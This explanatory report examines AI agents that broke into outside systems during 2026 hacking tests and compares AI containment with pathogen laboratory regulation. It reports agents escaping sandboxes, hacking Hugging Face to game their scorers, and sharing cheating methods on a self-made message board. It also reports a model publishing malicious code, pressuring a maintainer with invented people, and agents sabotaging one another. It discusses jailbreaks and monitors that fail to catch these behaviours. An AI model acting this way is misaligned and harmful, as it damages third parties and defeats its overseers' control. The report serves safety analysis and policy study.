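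Guan and colleagues avoided hosted models to show that even perfect controls by providers would not have stopped their worm. This supports the pathogen view's claim that nobody could switch off a spreading AI from one place. A future worm might also steal customers' access to hosted models to get more capable help, but a provider could cut off that access.

Yet almost everything the experiments used was a product. The models are public, and people download them to write programs and answer questions. Palisade ran its Qwen models in two publicly available coding tools, and Guan and colleagues note that millions of processors of the kinds they used have shipped. A worm might not have to carry its weights, since a copy on a new machine could download them from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did.

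Researchers have come closest to demonstrating a case in which a developer publishes a model's weights on purpose and someone else adds a harness and an instruction to spread. The usual escape story, in which the developer loses control of the weights, leaves this case out. Guan and colleagues could withhold their harness, but the model was already on other people's computers, where most users were presumably doing harmless work such as debugging code.

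## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

The researchers in the copying experiments owned or rented every machine their agents attacked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that agents under test had attacked computers belonging to other people. The testers had told the agents to break into something else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

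Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems behind Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in a sealed environment and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking.

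OpenAI reports that the agents got past the controls and reached the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Once they could run commands on one part of its service, they gained administrative control over several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also took passwords and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records over six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task.

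Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the flaw in their program could not be exploited in the way the test required. They soon worked out the flags another way, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check they expected.

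Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found on 5 and 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

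The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then shut down the research model, secured its weights and stopped further training.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from that search. In each one, Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access and had to find a flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, the model did have internet access.

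Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it continued after identifying the company as real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application, then stopped after determining that the firm was unrelated to the test. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems.

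In a September reassessment, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to check them for malicious code. The figure therefore probably overstates the harm. But one of the scanners leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. The September reassessment withdrew much of this defence. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5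 acknowledged that possibility more often but mostly carried on as before.

The agent dropped its plan only after being told unambiguously that the target was real, and even then, in 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. The replays cannot reproduce the original conditions exactly, but they suggest that the open connection was not the whole explanation.

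The reassessment also made the damage look more serious, because Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

### UK AISI's count

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

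Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. When the human maintainer questioned the code, the agent used invented people to press for its approval, but the maintainer rejected it. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* adds that Mythos 5's training sometimes kept it from hacking more extensively.

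In several runs, faulty test instructions encouraged this behavior by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought trained models needed to be told.

### Three agents with conflicting jobs

These were all hacking tests, which are a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to what a customer might do. Researchers told three copies of Claude to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. They watched for four hours, and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

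Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Anthropic calls this "self-replicating malware", although its examples are of sabotage on one shared machine, not of programs spreading to new machines.

Mythos 5 ended 98% of its conflicts with a truce, while most of Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's conflicts ended by force or never ended. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so a high truce rate does not mean they behaved well throughout. In an office, such conflicts would come from an ordinary management mistake, with three people giving three assistants incompatible orders.

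### The same questions for each case

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | UK AISI's tests | Conflicting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model a product? | GPT-5.6 Sol was; the research model, which did most of the damage, was not | Three were or soon became products; one was for internal research | Yes, but with its hacking filters switched off | Mostly, yes |
| What was its task? | Use a known flaw to retrieve a flag | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network | Rewrite a shared program |
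| Did it copy its weights? | OpenAI describes no copying | No, according to Anthropic | UK AISI describes no copying | Anthropic describes no copying |
| How did it stop? | Many runs ended, and OpenAI later shut the models down | One model stopped itself; the other runs ended or timed out | Staff ended all runs after an alert | By truce, lockout or giving up, or when time ran out |
| Who was harmed? | Hugging Face, and to a lesser extent users of two other services | Several organisations, one of which had records deleted | Nobody, as far as UK AISI knows, though the agent targeted real people | Nobody outside the test |
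| What remains unsaid? | Which training produced the behaviour | The organisations' names, and the root cause | When the agents understood that their targets were real | How often this happens in customers' own projects |

The gap about training matters most. The Decoder reports that METR, which employs two of the three outside investigators, wants every incident report to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. CyberScoop traces the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to May, when OpenAI was still training the research model. But the outside investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier training was outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, although the investigators say they noted any important removal. The public therefore depends on OpenAI to explain how the behaviour originated.

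### Did something dangerous get out?

The Hugging Face case closely resembles the first half of the weekend story. OpenAI built a barrier and agents got through it. When OpenAI repaired one hole, the agents found another within two days. People were also slow to notice. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions.

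Unlike in the second half of the weekend story, the agents did not copy themselves to other machines. They sent commands from machines that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI could stop them by switching off those machines. Their reproduction number, the measure used for worms, was zero because OpenAI had started every one of them. Hundreds of agents had days of internet access, and OpenAI describes none that tried to install itself elsewhere, which is some evidence that they were not inclined to. The evidence is weak because a copy that outlives the run would do little to help an agent capture a flag before the run ends, and because it is unclear whether these agents could have reached their own weights.

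Ways to cheat did spread between the agents through the message board. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours of its first message, and those that joined learned the methods and taught them to others. In this respect the board resembled a prompt worm. UK AISI saw similar spread on a smaller scale when one agent left public notes and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

Shutting down an agent did not remove what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain control of a system inside the company. This supports the pathogen view more than anything else in these cases, because stopping the original agents was not enough to clean up.

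The other cases give less support to the pathogen view. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction clarifying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Irregular's test had an open connection, and UK AISI had deliberately provided one. Better isolation would have prevented both sets of incidents, but the models did not break out, because they used connections their testers had given them.

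### Or were these faulty products?

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the agents' conduct in UK AISI's cases "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish to the letter and ignores what the person meant. The term also fits the other cases, because the agents in all of them were trying to finish an assigned job. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

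On this reading, the dangerous trait is one that customers want. OpenAI had trained its research model to keep working on difficult tasks, as a company would want an agent that repairs software overnight to do. When the task was impossible, the same persistence led to a break-in. OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but liable to make misbehaviour worse.

Like other product faults, this one can be measured and reduced. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still far too often for a safe product. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. A company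 therefore can't rely on rules it states only once, at the start of a long job.

Both companies say, based on their own assessments, that the safeguards on their commercial products would have caught the main incidents. But Anthropic's tests also found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as a simulation. The hospital group would have a similar problem if it used one AI model to check another's orders.

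The product view fits the research model less well. That model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, but it had no customers and was never going to have any, so the harm did not come from wide use. UK AISI warns that harm can come from agents inside a research organisation as well as from people misusing public models. The product view can still cover harm to Hugging Face, which had not bought the model, since a faulty car can also hit people who never bought one.

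The product view better explains why the agents attacked, and the pathogen view why nobody stopped them in time. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly regards the break-in as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### How much can test incidents show?

These cases don't show how often AI agents in general break into outside systems. They happened in tests where people had asked for hacking, switched off filters and sometimes set impossible tasks, which made an attack more likely than in ordinary office use. Anthropic found 6 affected runs in its first search, or about one in 23,500, while UK AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, while UK AISI also included attempts. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, which shows how much the result depends on the test set-up and on what is counted.

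The sample may also leave out cases, because it includes only organisations that searched their records and published the results. Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's tests, but it is weak evidence about customers' agents or companies that have not searched. Agents may also cause problems in ordinary use, since Anthropic based the experiment with conflicting jobs on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment.

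More cases came to light as more people looked for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as UK AISI, and that some of the attempts had succeeded. Later in August, Risky Bulletin added Meta to the companies with reported incidents. After Anthropic's July announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. By September there were several more disclosures, although many involved the same few models and the same kind of test.

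In September METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was a separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Most of what the public knows about the four break-ins still comes from Anthropic, which has had to correct its account once.

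## What would it take to isolate AI as laboratories isolate pathogens?

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program covers more than 80 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and with a few exceptions nobody may possess, use or transfer one without registering first. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examined the programme as a possible model for AI regulation, partly because it covers research as well as finished products. Regulators can usually wait until a car company has a car to sell, but a laboratory worker can catch a disease long before the research produces a vaccine. A dangerous AI model could likewise cause harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's research model did at Hugging Face.

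Laboratories grade the hazard before they start, get a licence for the site, keep an inventory, vet their staff, let inspectors in and report accidents. Each step has a rough equivalent for training runs and model weights, though some equivalents are much better than others.

### Grading the hazard before work begins

Before choosing a biosafety level, a US laboratory considers how easily the organism infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and what the staff plan to do with it. Before training a model, an AI developer would have to estimate what it will be able to do and have matching safeguards ready.

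This is probably the weakest match, because the pathogen already exists and the model doesn't. When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, it acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover known pathogens, while its higher levels were for systems that nobody had built. It therefore planned to test each model during training, every time the effective computing power used (a measure that allows for better methods) grew fourfold. It also tried to set the warning threshold low enough to leave a sixfold margin, so that a model just below the threshold at one test could not become dangerous before the next. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because nobody could yet predict models' abilities well enough to set its size.

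Biologists have the same difficulty with organisms that nobody has made yet. The Select Agent Program works from a list of known dangers, so it misses new engineered pathogens, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the largest catastrophic risk in biology. In 2010 a US National Research Council committee concluded that regulators would not be able for many decades to predict an organism's danger reliably enough from its genetic sequence instead.

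Canada deals with this better by licensing the activity. A laboratory that does research with human pathogens must explain how it will control the risks, including the risk that an experiment makes a pathogen more dangerous, even if the resulting pathogen isn't on any list. Canada also lists especially sensitive organisms, but they account for only 0.2% of the work it regulates. A similar AI law would apply to any training run that might produce a dangerous ability. Someone would still have to judge which runs those are, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest slowing or pausing development where nobody can make that judgment.

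A US laboratory can also get an exemption for a weakened strain of a listed organism. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is not really like a weakened strain, though its developer might ask for similar treatment. When Anthropic graded a model in 2023, it disregarded such training because a thief with the weights could almost certainly undo it for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

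### Licensing the site and counting the copies

To register, a laboratory names the organisms it wants to work with, appoints an official responsible for compliance, writes security and accident plans, and passes an inspection. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to train models above a certain size. Registration would carry over to AI fairly well. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a regulator could probably find the sites more easily than a secret biology laboratory. The regulator could also leave most programmers alone, just as the Select Agent Program covers only about 300 organisations.

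But a model's size is a poor guide to some of its dangers. The Toronto worm was built around a small, public model that ran on one processor, so its builders would not have needed a licence for large training runs. Licensing can also be slow. A senior official at a high-security laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers expected to wait a year for registration. An AI model could be obsolete by the end of a wait that long.

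Registered laboratories also keep an inventory, for example of vials. A developer could similarly record every copy of a model's weights and everyone who can access each one. But an inventory wouldn't reveal that a thief had copied a file, because the original would still be there. Counting vials has a similar weakness, because a scientist can take a trace of a culture and grow more elsewhere.

Weights are easier to guard than pathogens in one respect, because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the developer limits all traffic leaving the building to 10 megabits per second. Stealing the weights over the network would take more than nine days, even if the thief had the whole connection. Anthropic introduced limits of this general kind in 2025.

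This works much better for a sealed research model than for a product. If customers receive a billion answers a day, each of about 2 kilobytes, the provider must send out 2,000 gigabytes daily, twice the size of the stolen file. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers could hide them in that traffic. The developer can still tightly limit how much data leaves the machines that store the weights, but selling the model makes the simplest version of the defence impossible.

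### Vetting, inspecting and reporting

The FBI checks the background of everyone who works with a select agent. A government could require the same checks for employees with access to model weights. Developers already restrict that access. In 2024, Anthropic planned to grant it only temporarily and to require a reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval.

But in May 2025, Anthropic decided that its level 3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained in its changelog that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They were more likely to defeat the safeguards with a trick than to obtain a stolen model, so the few employees able to steal one made little difference. This argument is sensible on the product view, but it would be a bad one for a model that could spread by itself, since one dishonest employee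 would be enough to release it.

AI developers also face an insider risk from their own models, and background checks on staff would not reduce it. Unlike a virus, which does no work in the laboratory that studies it, an AI model may write the software that protects its own weights. Anthropic's 2026 policy therefore includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor.

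Inspectors visit a registered laboratory before it starts, every three years after that, and at least once in between, often without warning. From 2003 to 2016, the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations. Between 2014 and 2021, it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission. Twenty did need it, and the programme refused eight of those. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take these figures as evidence that the programme works. The figures suggest that inspectors find serious faults and that the programme is willing to refuse requests, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews with three former officials of the agency that runs the programme.

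AI developers would be harder to inspect than pathogen laboratories. Three years is far too long between visits, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Governments would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire inspectors. For now, a developer can largely decide who inspects it. Anthropic has promised a public risk report every three to six months, but it has to get an outside review only when the report covers a very capable model and leaves out important information.

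Laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. "Release" is harder to define for AI. If it meant that a model's weights had left the developer's computers, OpenAI would have had nothing to report about Hugging Face, because its agents did their damage from OpenAI's own machines. A useful rule would have to cover any agent that acts on a system without permission. It would also have to require records good enough to trace such agents, since OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents were its own.

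### How did self-replication drop out of the safety thresholds?

In its first policy, Anthropic made early signs of self-replication one of two triggers for AI Safety Level 3. A model would meet this trigger if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks in the laboratory, with nobody trying to stop it. Anthropic would then have to pause training until it had protected the weights well enough that criminal groups were unlikely to steal them.

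Anthropic did not expect a model at this level to escape on its own, because even simple security would probably stop it. It worried that someone might steal the model and that later improvements might then let it spread. It also sketched a fourth level for a model that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world, but that people could still stop with a concentrated effort.

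In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more tests, and Anthropic would prepare stronger safeguards faster but would no longer have to apply them automatically. A critic complained in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that the company had not explained the change. The changelog does give a brief reason. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and now believed that replication at the level it had first chosen did not require level 3 safeguards. The changelog gives no evidence for this belief.

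*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another commentary on the 2024 version, points out that the first policy required "containment", which was meant to cover theft of the weights by the model itself as well as by people. The 2024 version required only "security" and did not discuss a model's escape, apart from a note that replication might deserve attention.

The February 2026 version has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns AI that can automate research. Replication is not among them, and none of the main changes Anthropic lists for the next three versions adds it back.

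Anthropic explained the rewrite as a whole but did not say why it left out replication. Its reasons were that models could approach a threshold without anyone being sure whether they had crossed it, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve the highest level of security alone. These are grounds for doubting fixed thresholds in general, but they don't make replication less dangerous. Anthropic has not dropped the concern entirely. It still recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong case that those models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, as a model that escaped and spread could.

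OpenAI moved replication to a research category in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It uses such categories for dangers that might be severe but do not yet meet its tests for closer tracking, which include being plausible, measurable and hard to reverse. The category excludes replication that relies on abilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. This is partly reasonable, because a model that cannot break into other machines will have trouble spreading. But much of the improvement in Palisade's copying test came from ordinary computer administration, which a hacking threshold could easily miss.

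The changes at Anthropic had limited immediate effect because the protections that replication would have triggered are already in place. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 over concerns about chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic no longer has a rule requiring it to stop training on evidence of replication alone. That rule would have been more useful in 2026 than in 2023, when agents could barely complete the first steps of replication.

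### How did the Toronto team contain its worm?

The Toronto worm is one of the few AI systems that researchers have treated much like a dangerous organism. It sometimes changed its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. Guan and colleagues therefore assumed that it could disable any safeguard on a machine it controlled. They put the safeguards in the software that runs the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

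The team used four barriers. The first blocked all traffic out of the test network except what the team had specifically allowed. The second simulated internet access for the worm but supplied only files the team had saved in advance. The third closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory's servers, including the requests computers send to look up internet addresses. The fourth prevented the worm from starting unless it could confirm that it was inside the sealed network. Other programs continuously checked the barriers and repaired any that failed.

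The team also left important details about the worm out of the paper. Before publishing, it consulted the university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. Only vetted researchers will see the code, but the team plans to publish the imitation company network so that others can test defences on it.

Conditions favoured isolation because the team needed only measurements from the worm, and the model behind it was fairly weak. A company training a commercial agent has a reason to let it practise on real websites, and every connection is another route out. A more capable model would also be better at finding flaws in the barriers.

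### What did the 2026 pauses stop?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the training that prepared its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause would last two weeks and that OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

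OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on internet address lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

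The Toronto team had closed the address-lookup route, which suggests that some of the failures were ordinary gaps in containment, which a developer can fix without first learning how to control its models' goals. OpenAI may not have been able to simply copy the team's design, though, since it trains far more agents on far more varied tasks.

The pauses restricted development much more than products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, and launched GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of the month. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when it was safe to continue, which a biology laboratory cannot do once the government has suspended its registration.

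### Should isolation be temporary or permanent?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to go much further. In 2025 its researchers proposed a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about three times as many as GPT-3 needed, and research that could lead to AI far more capable than people. Governments would monitor every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Existing AI applications could remain in use.

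MIRI argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that people might not get a second attempt. If both claims are true, a better laboratory would not be enough, because even a small chance of escape could be unacceptable. The safest policy would be not to make the system until people knew how to control it. Biology has a precedent for this, since Canada does not license any work with smallpox. The argument will be much less convincing to anyone who thinks developers will learn to control these systems by building slightly weaker ones.

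The treaty would do little about open-weight models that are already public, such as the one behind the Toronto worm. It would contain them only to the extent that governments controlled the chips needed to run them.

A second objection is that a sealed model would earn little from sales. That is true, but its developer could still use it to write software and design better models. The model's value would give the company a strong reason to connect it to more of its own systems, which could weaken the isolation even if no one released the model.

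The objection about rivals is harder to answer. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. But it says it will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have adequate safeguards that it has not yet matched.

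Every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. The argument is a good reason not to rely on voluntary pauses, and it supports a treaty more than it undermines one. Countries could still cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Big data centres are harder to hide than laboratories, but better training methods will let developers do more with fewer chips, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit on chips.

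Isolating a model only during development is much less demanding than isolating it permanently. The developer keeps the model on a closed network, tests it, fixes the problems it can, and then releases it. The delay costs some months of income, but people still get the benefits. Anthropic's first policy had a similar aim of making powerful models safe to use rather than prohibiting them. Permanent isolation gives up those benefits, and every developer has to maintain it for as long as the danger lasts.

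To isolate a model temporarily, a developer needs a test for when to end the isolation, and such tests are not yet good enough. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A developer that waited for a clear answer might never release anything, but if it set a date in advance, it would release the model without knowing the risk.

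A few months of isolation can still be useful even if they don't settle whether the model is safe. If an isolated model finds a thousand flaws in widely used software, the developer can report them and give owners time to install the fixes. The model would then be less dangerous when released, even if nobody had learned more about what it was inclined to do.

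## How can a dangerous AI product be restricted while people use it?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government restricted both models three days later and the company switched them off for everyone. This episode involved most of the tools for restricting a product already in use.

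### Refusing dangerous requests

A provider can train its model to decline some requests. It can also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them usually gains nothing harmful. This safety margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

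Because attackers are rare, a classifier with a safety margin can block many more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It then blocks about 100 harmless requests for each attack. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by passing Fable 5's blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

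A classifier also can't determine how a person will use the answer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack using Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the filters misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it. *Cybersecurity*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA, reports that Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the test, so filters hindered only the victim.

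Refusals also fail when users trick the model. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers got Claude past its safeguards and had it do 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to these tricks, called jailbreaks, and tries to make the serious ones hard to find. That is a sensible aim if each jailbreak helps one attacker, but it is much less reassuring if a single jailbreak could release an AI worm.

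### Monitoring use

A filter mostly checks one exchange at a time, but the provider can also monitor for patterns across many. Asking a model to scan a company's network is ordinary, but an account that scans 40 unrelated companies in one night probably belongs to a criminal. The provider can close the account, report its owner and use the case to improve the filters. CBS News reports that Anthropic did all of this after it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

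In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic staff Guru, Moix and Klein analysed a year of investigations into how attackers used AI. They question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are. If it doesn't, monitoring is harder, because a provider can't safely ignore customers who seem like amateurs.

Monitoring works only if the provider can see requests and link related ones. An attacker can divide a job among several accounts or providers, and return under another name after a ban. Some honest customers also have good reasons to keep their requests private. The hospital group, for example, might not want a software company's staff reading patients' records. Providers also often detect misuse only after it has done some harm, which is a bigger problem with an agent that can break into a company overnight than with a fraud ring that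 operates for months.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model has to do the monitoring itself. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. A careful bank can replace those safeguards with its own, but a criminal running the model won't.

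### Tiered access

Tiered access means giving vetted users more of a model's capabilities than the public gets. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and offered it to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports that Anthropic counted more than 10,000 flaws, and that partners found flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000, of which 400 were high-risk or critical.

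This is a large benefit even if Anthropic's count is too high. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and owners install it. Cloudflare can fix its own systems within days, whereas a flaw in a popular program may remain on other people's computers for years.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after classifying it as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability. Customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI can therefore sell Astra to a law firm or a school without providing advanced hacking abilities, as long as the filters work.

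Vetting has to keep out attackers without excluding too many of the people they might attack. If 1,000 people have access and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The provider can cancel a leaked password but not leaked weights. Excluding defenders may be the more common mistake. Hugging Face would have had a strong claim to fewer filters, but it needed them removed in the middle of an attack. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced a programme to bring its best models and its engineers to companies that supply power and water systems. This would protect more of the people who need it, though a small town's waterworks may still have nobody to act on the findings.

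Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. The agents that attacked outsiders in the summer of 2026 were working for OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI, which would pass any vetting. Tiered access gives trusted users a model with fewer filters, so the model needs the closest monitoring when they use it, even if they are the least likely to misuse it.

### Withdrawal from the market

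On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

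Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Moonshot is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If this is right, the order removed one product, but other models still had the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it says US government testers agreed that both its old and its new safeguards were extremely strong.

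The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. Mythos 5 returned only for approved organisations. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government's action had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model.

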